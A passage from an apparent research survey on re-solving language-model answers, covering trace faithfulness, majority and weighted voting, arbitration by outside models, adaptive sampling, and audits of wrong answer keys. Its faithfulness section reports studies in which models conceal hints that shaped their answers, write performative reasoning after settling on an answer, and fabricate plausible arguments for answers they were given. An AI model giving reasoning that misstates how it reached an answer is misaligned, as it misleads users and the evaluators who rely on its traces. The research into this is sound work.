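Changing the answer to fit the trace did more harm than good. On the same set of questions, 13% of these interventions corrected a wrong answer and 56% made a correct one wrong. The researchers suggest that the traces also contained the wrong options that users had pushed. A blind re-solve would remove that pressure, although they didn't test one.

### Did the model use the argument it wrote?

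*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines a trace as faithful if it identifies all the factors that caused the answer and correctly describes how they relate. A valid argument can be unfaithful. For example, a model might remember 1/11 from a textbook and then write out Solution B's calculation. A matching calculation from a second solver doesn't show whether this happened.

Researchers often test faithfulness by putting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it when it affects the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, cites a later study in which twelve reasoning models acknowledged the hints in 87.5% of cases in their internal reasoning, but in only 28.6% in their responses to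 the user. The rate seems to depend heavily on the models tested and on whether one reads their internal reasoning or their responses.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the internal activity of nine open models to estimate when each had settled on the right answer. On only 61.9% of steps did their estimates match the point where the answer appeared in the trace. In most mismatches, the model had apparently settled on an answer and kept writing. Replacing the text of such steps hardly changed accuracy, which suggests that the answer didn't depend on them.

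The measure is crude, because it counts a model as settled once the right answer's probability exceeds 30%, barely more than chance on a four-option question. But the results were similar with thresholds from 10% to 50%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a more direct case. Anthropic researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it sometimes made up a plausible argument for an answer it had been given, and nothing in the text revealed this.

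Traces are probably more reliable on harder problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. A long calculation is therefore more likely than an argument about a famous dice puzzle to show how the model got its answer.

*Position* (2026) describes another way to test a trace, which is to change a detail of the question that was decisive in the trace and check whether the model's answer changes as the trace implies. If a model wrote Solution C and actually used that method, it should answer 1/107 for three dice. An answer of 1/91 would suggest that it used another method, at least on the new question.

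We might also ask a model why it changed its answer, but its explanation may not help much. Jeripity Venkata gave eight models 200 factual questions along with documents that contradicted the correct answers. In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's claim under one prompt and rejected it under another. The two explanations in these cases had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for unrelated questions. For example, when asked whether Tsutomu Seki was a politician, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the same facts about an astronomer and guitarist under both prompts but reached opposite conclusions.

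This is only weak evidence that the explanations were unfaithful. Two texts about the same person will look similar, and a single "not" can reverse a conclusion while barely changing the score. The models' confidence ratings also contained some information. On obscure questions, the ratings were slightly higher when the model had known the fact beforehand, but this explained only about 2% of the variation.

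### When the explanation matters

The explanation is worth checking when people rely on it and not just on the answer. Someone placing a single bet on the dice needs only the answer, so checking the explanation would be a waste of effort.

A teacher who grades only the final answer would give Solution C full marks, and the student would then get the three-dice problem wrong. The teacher needs to find the double counting to correct it. The third question also matters here, because an explanation the student made up afterward won't reveal the misconception.

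In an audit, the reasoning is often the evidence. Santano points out that safety evaluators read traces to see whether a model noticed a constraint or weighed the consequences of an action. If the trace had no connection to the action, a second model choosing the same action doesn't make the trace valid evidence.

Developers also train models on other models' traces. Ling and colleagues warn that this can pass on faulty steps, even when the answers are right. If a developer keeps every trace that ends in 1/11, Solution C will be in the training data along with Solution B.

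## If the re-solve disagrees, which answer should stand, and when is it worth running?

Suppose the first answer to the dice puzzle was 1/12 and a blind re-solve gives 1/11. The second answer is right, but we can't infer that from the order. Neither solver saw the other's work, so we could have run them in the opposite order and got the same two answers.

Which answer should stand depends on how often each solver is right. The two independent solvers in the earlier worked example, each right on 70% of questions, disagree on 43.8%. Only the first is right on 21% of all questions, only the second on another 21%, and both are wrong in different ways on 1.8%. Each answer is therefore right in 48% of disputes. If the first solver is instead right 90% of the time and the second stays at 70%, the first solver's answer is right in 78% of disputes and the second's in 20%.

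### Rules for choosing between answers

The simplest way to settle a disagreement is to add a third solver and take the majority answer. If each solver is right 70% of the time and the third agrees with one of the first two, their shared answer is right about 74% of the time. On harder questions, where each solver is right only half the time, the shared answer is right a little over 50% of the time.

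If the solvers have track records, we can give their votes different weights. On a yes-or-no question with independent failures, the best weights follow a standard formula:

weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

A solver that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. Two of the weaker solvers (1.69 together) don't outweigh the stronger one, but three (2.54) do. Accuracy should be measured on similar questions, ideally disputed ones, because a solver that does well overall may do much worse on those. Solvers that share errors should also get less weight than the formula gives them.

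A check that settles the contested claim is better than any vote. In one example from Shen and Yao, the dispute was whether the minimum of (x³ + 2y³ + 4z³) / xyz for positive numbers is 6 or 7. Three outside solvers voted 6, 7 and 6, but one of the votes for 6 came after the solver had miscalculated a value as 9. Substituting x³ = 4, y³ = 2 and z³ = 1 is more convincing. The numerator is then 12 and xyz is 2, so the expression equals 6 and its minimum can't be 7. A short proof shows that it never goes below 6.

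If there is no such check, we can try another method, such as writing a program if both earlier solvers used prose, or leave the matter open. Suppose a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. If each answer has a 48% chance of being right, giving either one does slightly more harm than good on average, so it is better to give no answer.

### Counting corrections and damage

Any rule that can replace an answer will correct some wrong answers and damage some right ones. These are the helpful fixes and harmful flips that Dip and colleagues count. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, shows how they combine. If p is the accuracy of the first answers, then:

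change in accuracy = (1 − p) × correction rate − p × damage rate

The correction rate is the share of wrong first answers that become right, and the damage rate is the share of right first answers that become wrong.

Suppose a re-solve corrects 40% of wrong answers and damages 5% of right ones. If the first answers are 75% accurate, accuracy changes by 0.25 × 40% − 0.75 × 5% = 6.25 points. If they are 95% accurate, it changes by 0.05 × 40% − 0.95 × 5% = −2.75 points. To break even, the correction rate must be 3 times the damage rate in the first case and 19 times in the second. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that this matters especially for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

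Reitich measured both rates with two older models on 500 arithmetic problems. Each model solved the problems alone, then solved them again while looking at the other's worked solution:

| Model | Accuracy alone | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers damaged | Accuracy after seeing the other's solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 83.8% | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 67.4% |
| Mistral | 34.6% | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 85.2% |

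Mistral improved a lot, but keeping Llama's original answers would have given 83.8%. The second attempts weren't blind, so these rates don't carry over to a blind re-solve. They do show how much accuracy can suffer when a weaker solver can influence a stronger one's answers.

You can't tell from a change in accuracy alone how many right answers a review made wrong and how many wrong answers it corrected. Reitich reanalyses an older result in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 problems, and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. The review could have made 8 right answers wrong and corrected none of the 9 wrong ones, or made 17 wrong and corrected all 9.

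### Shen and Yao's arbitration method

Shen and Yao call their method Disagreement-triggered Independent Arbitration. It works as follows:

1. The base model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, gives a final answer when it finishes reasoning. It also gives a midway answer if it becomes confident enough at a turning point in its reasoning.
2. If there is no midway answer, or the two answers match, the final answer stands.
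3. If they differ, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o mini each solve the question blind.
4. If at least two of the three agree on an answer that is neither the midway nor the final one, that answer wins.
5. Otherwise, whichever of the base model's two answers has more votes stands.

Suppose the base model's midway answer to the dice puzzle is 1/12 and its final answer is 1/11. The outside solvers could vote in several ways:

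| Outside votes | Votes for 1/12 | Votes for 1/11 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/11, 1/11, 1/12 | 1 | 2 | 1/11 stands |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/11 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 wins |
| 1/12, 1/11, 1/6 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 1/6, 1/10, 1/36 | 0 | 0 | Tie |

In the second row, two solvers misread "at least one six" as "the first die is a six", and their wrong answer replaces a correct one.

Shen and Yao give no rule for ties. A one-to-one tie can also occur when one solver gives no usable answer and the other two split. The natural default is the final answer, since the system would have returned it without arbitration. But a tie means the panel hasn't settled the dispute, so calling another solver or leaving the question open would be better where possible.

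### Accuracy and cost

Besides the rise from 70.8% to 73.8% with Qwen3-4B, average accuracy over the seven benchmarks rose from 72.5% to 75.0% with Qwen3-8B. The trigger fired on about 17% of all questions with either model. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Benchmark | Base model alone | With arbitration | Questions triggered | Tokens, relative to one solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 59.0% | 66.0% | 33.7% | 2.90 |
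| GPQA Diamond | 51.0% | 59.6% | 2.0% | 2.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | 68.0% | 70.3% | 19.4% | 3.04 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 89.5% | 91.0% | 11.0% | 2.38 |
| DetectBench (finding clues in a story) | 67.7% | 69.2% | 20.8% | 2.80 |
| MuSR | 63.5% | 64.0% | 21.5% | 2.78 |
| MATH | 96.7% | 96.7% | 7.7% | 2.21 |

On MuSiQue, the gain was 21 questions out of 300. On MATH, the smaller model gained nothing and the larger one went from 294 right answers to 293. With only six to ten wrong answers to correct, there was little room for improvement.

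The GPQA Diamond gain can't be entirely due to arbitration. With Qwen3-4B, the trigger fired on 4 of the 198 questions, yet the number of right answers rose by 17. With Qwen3-8B, it fired on 2 questions and the number rose by 4. The rest of the gain may come from a different run of the base model. Even if arbitration corrected every question it fired on, the average gain over the seven benchmarks would fall from 3.1 to about 2.1 points with Qwen3-4B and from 2.5 to about 2.3 points with Qwen3-8B.

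Shen and Yao don't report separately how many wrong answers the panel corrected and how many right answers it made wrong. With Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, the panel was right on 58 of the 106 disputed questions, and the number of right answers rose by 14, so the base model must have been right on about 44 of them. The panel could have corrected 14 wrong answers and made no right answers wrong, or done many more of both.

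The method used about 2.7 times as many tokens as a single solution with Qwen3-4B and 2.6 times as many with Qwen3-8B. It used most of these tokens before calling the panel, which works on only one question in six. On GPQA Diamond, the method used 2.63 times as many tokens as a single solution, although at most 2% of questions reached the panel.

The base model has to produce a midway answer and a final answer for every question. In several published examples, the two traces start with different wording, which suggests that they come from separate runs. The token counts also suggest this. DEER, a method that stops a model's reasoning early, uses the same kind of confidence test to obtain an answer. On GPQA Diamond with Qwen3-4B, it uses 1.60 times as many tokens as a full solution. Adding the full solution brings the total to 2.60 times, which is almost all the tokens that arbitration uses.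 On MATH, the same sum is 2.18, and arbitration actually uses 2.21.

On the other five benchmarks, this sum leaves the equivalent of about one more full solution unexplained. That remainder is about as large on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where 11% of questions reached the panel, as on MuSiQue, where 34% did, so the panel is unlikely to be the main cause there either. Using fewer tokens to detect doubtful answers would probably save more tokens than using a smaller panel. It might not save more money, since tokens from large outside models may be more expensive.

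### Are the outside solvers just stronger?

With Qwen3-4B and the same pool of outside models, blind arbitration raised accuracy by 3.1 points, the exchange of answers by 1.8 and the judge by only 0.7. This suggests that how the outside models are used matters, although some of the gain may come from their knowing more than a small Qwen model.

But the exchange still achieved more than half of the gain, which suggests that a good part of it comes from the models' strength. The averages also include the puzzling GPQA result. Without it, arbitration gains 2.1 points and the exchange gains 0.7, while the judge loses 0.5. Blind arbitration then looks better relative to the alternatives, though MuSiQue again accounts for most of its lead over the exchange.

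The panel also produced small gains with the 80-billion-parameter base model, but these may not count against the objection, because the panel may still have had the strongest solver. The base model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Nananukul and Kejriwal list one of the outside models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as using 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters at a time.

Shen and Yao don't report how each outside model scores when working alone on every question, which would be the most useful comparison. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone scored well above 75%, it would make more sense to use it from the start than to arbitrate between two answers from a small model. In most of the tests, the panel was right on just over half of the disputed questions, which doesn't suggest that its members are overwhelmingly strong. But those questions were selected because the base model gave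 conflicting answers to them, so they were probably harder than average.

### Choosing which questions to solve again

The accounting formula suggests re-solving where the first answer is likely to be wrong. Dip and colleagues tested this with active verification, in which Qwen3-4B checks its own attempt. They trained a small classifier to predict when a check would turn a wrong answer into a right one. It looked at the problem, the attempt and signs such as whether the model had run out of tokens. These are the results on MATH500:

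| Policy | Accuracy | Attempts checked | Right answers damaged, as a share of all questions | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, limit of 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 0% | 0% | 4,313 |
| Check every attempt | 75.5% | 100% | 2.2% | 8,125 |
| Check selected attempts | 76.3% | 48.2% | 1.0% | 7,104 |
| First attempt, limit of 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 0% | 0% | 5,124 |

Each policy's net gain plus its damage equals the share of questions it corrected. That share was 18.7% of all questions when every attempt was checked and 18.3% with selective checking. The classifier therefore kept almost all the corrections and avoided more than half of the damage.

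Yet allowing a longer first attempt worked about as well as selective checking and used 28% fewer tokens. Many of the original failures had run out of space. The same was true on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, where 38 of 1,319 attempts were cut off. Checking raised the accuracy of those attempts from 15.8% to 52.6%, but lowered the accuracy of the finished ones from 95.7% to 94.6%. Overall, checking every attempt corrected as many answers as it made wrong.

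All of these checks were reviews, and a blind re-solve could correct and damage answers at different rates. It is probably still better to give the first solver enough room before running a second. Simple signals may also be enough to recognise the doubtful cases. A classifier that used only signals such as the attempt's length and whether it was complete scored 75.9%, 0.4 points below the best classifier.

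*Route-Verify-Vote* (Xiao, 2026) took more samples for a question when the vote was close. It was tested in a competition with 1,000 questions that combined facts about time, space, nature and social relations. Each question had four options, and the model had to pick every correct one and no wrong ones. The system started with 32 samples per question from one model. If the most frequent answer led by fewer than 12 votes, the system took another 32 samples, and it repeated this up to a limit of 512.

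| Samples per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 32 | 75.9% |
| 64 | 76.6% |
| 512 | 77.3% |
| Depending on the vote, 63.4 on average | 77.3% |

The adaptive method matched the accuracy of 512 samples per question with about an eighth of the compute. It stopped after the first 32 samples on 613 questions, and only one question reached the limit. It answered seven more questions correctly than giving every question 64 samples did.

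More samples are most likely to change the answer when the vote is close. In a smaller trial that began with 16 samples, Xiao drew 16 more for the 201 questions where the lead was at most six votes. The most frequent answer changed on 33 of them, and 29 of those had a lead of two votes or fewer. Most of the corrections came from these close votes, but right answers were also most likely to be replaced by wrong ones there.

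The threshold of 12 requires a smaller share of the vote as samples accumulate. With two competing answers, it requires a vote of 22 to 10 at first, but only 134 to 122 after 256 samples. Xiao breaks ties in favor of the answer whose traces are shorter on average, but doesn't test that rule separately.

All these samples came from the same model, so they couldn't correct the mistakes it makes consistently. Xiao then added an equal number of samples from a second model on three of the eight question types, and accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.4%. That gain of 21 questions is larger than the 14 gained by going from 32 to 512 samples of one model. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the second model, because Xiao chose the three question types after seeing results on the same test.

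### Errors that never trigger a re-solve

A system that re-solves only disputed questions never looks again at an error on which all its answers agree. Shen and Yao's figures for Qwen3-8B show how many errors this can leave:

| Benchmark | Wrong answers left after arbitration | Of these, on questions the panel never saw |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 94 | 46 |
| DetectBench | 85 | 59 |
| MuSR | 73 | 54 |
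| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 22 | 10 |
| All four | 274 | 169 |

The panel therefore could not have fixed about 62% of the remaining errors, however good it was. The problem was much worse on GPQA Diamond, where the trigger fired on only 2 of the 198 questions and the system got 77 wrong.

McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Disagreement*, call this "correlated agreement blindness". They studied network security alarms using simple classifiers instead of language models. They worry that classifiers tend to agree more as they improve, which makes disagreement a weaker warning in the cases where they fail together.

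Shen and Yao's larger base models fit this pattern. On MMLU-Pro, going from the 8-billion to the 80-billion-parameter model reduced the share of wrong answers before arbitration from 28.6% to 23.1%. The share of questions that triggered the panel fell much more sharply, from 17.4% to 9.1%. A smaller share of the larger model's mistakes showed up as disagreement.

Xiao's vote margins have the same weakness. On 457 of the 1,000 questions, the model gave the same answer in all 16 samples. Under a rule based on margins, these questions get no more samples, even when the answer is wrong.

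One remedy is to re-solve a random sample of the agreed answers with a different model or method. Suppose a system has agreed answers to 1,000 questions and a person re-solves 100 of them by an exact method. If 8 are wrong, the other 900 probably contain around 70 more errors. The sample doesn't identify those errors, but it shows whether the trigger misses enough errors to justify re-solving everything.

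### Re-solving the answer key

An answer key is also an earlier solution that a re-solve can overturn. Keys usually deserve more trust than a single model's answer, so replacing a key should require stronger evidence. A vote can identify suspicious keys, but a person or an exact calculation should determine whether they are wrong.

*MathDuels* automates the whole process with a model that reviews the rival solutions and can replace the official answer. Nineteen models wrote 570 problems, and GPT-5.4 reviewed those where at least one solver's answer differed from the official one. It excluded 11 problems as faulty, but the paper doesn't report how many official answers it replaced.

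To test this verifier, the researchers repeated its work on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models agreed on whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time, but they disagreed on about ten problems, nearly as many as the total number of exclusions. They chose different answers on two of the problems they both kept, and each was wrong once. After two more attempts and a vote, each model switched to the right answer.

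Both verifiers were also contestants. About 39% of the valid problems never reached the verifier, because every solver had agreed with the official answer.

Several audits from 2026 relied on people or exact programs and report how many reference answers changed:

| Audit | How the researchers found suspicious answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), on Islamic scholarship | A trial run with models flagged 462 questions for experts | 112 questions corrected, with 78 revisions to reference answers |
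| *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on statistics exams | They checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right | 2 wrong keys in one exam, none in two others |
| *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), on tax rules | They restored a rule that the reference program had left out, then ran it again | 27 of 300 reference answers changed |

In the first of these, experts corrected 24% of the flagged questions, very close to the share of wrong keys in the cybersecurity audit (238 of 998). Some of the 78 revisions only clarified or completed a reference answer, so fewer than 24% were actually wrong. In medicine, Nananukul and Kejriwal found 94 questions on which at least eight of twelve models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. Their auditor's doubts about the key held up on 59 of these.

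The tax example shows that a symbolic route needs auditing too. The program that produced the answer key omitted an instruction to keep a certain amount from falling below zero. Running it again would have reproduced all 27 faulty answers. The researchers found the mistake by checking the encoding, comparing the program with the written instructions.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit 308 apparent errors on six benchmarks. They attributed only 19 to the model, 194 to faulty questions or reference solutions, and 95 to the grader. In one grading error, P/(3√6) was marked wrong because the reference solution gave the equivalent √6P/18. Putting both answers in the same form settles a disagreement like this without re-solving the problem.

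Physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions in a condensed matter benchmark, fixing unclear wording as well as wrong answers, and excluded one other question. These corrections raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grading method.

For another benchmark, CritPt, the official answers weren't available, so the physicists derived their own. On 56 challenges with their original wording, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against the new answers. Its published score on all 70 challenges was 32.3%. The missing 14 can't explain the difference, because the model would still have scored about 66% if it had failed all of them. However, the reviewers also examined the models' responses, so their agreement with a model is less independent than it would be if they had derived the answers fully blind.

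On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists audited only questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. This finds wrong answer keys efficiently, but it can only raise that model's score. If a key is wrong and the model makes the same mistake, the answer counts as right and nobody checks it. Auditors could estimate how often this happens by also re-solving a random sample of questions where the model and the key agree.
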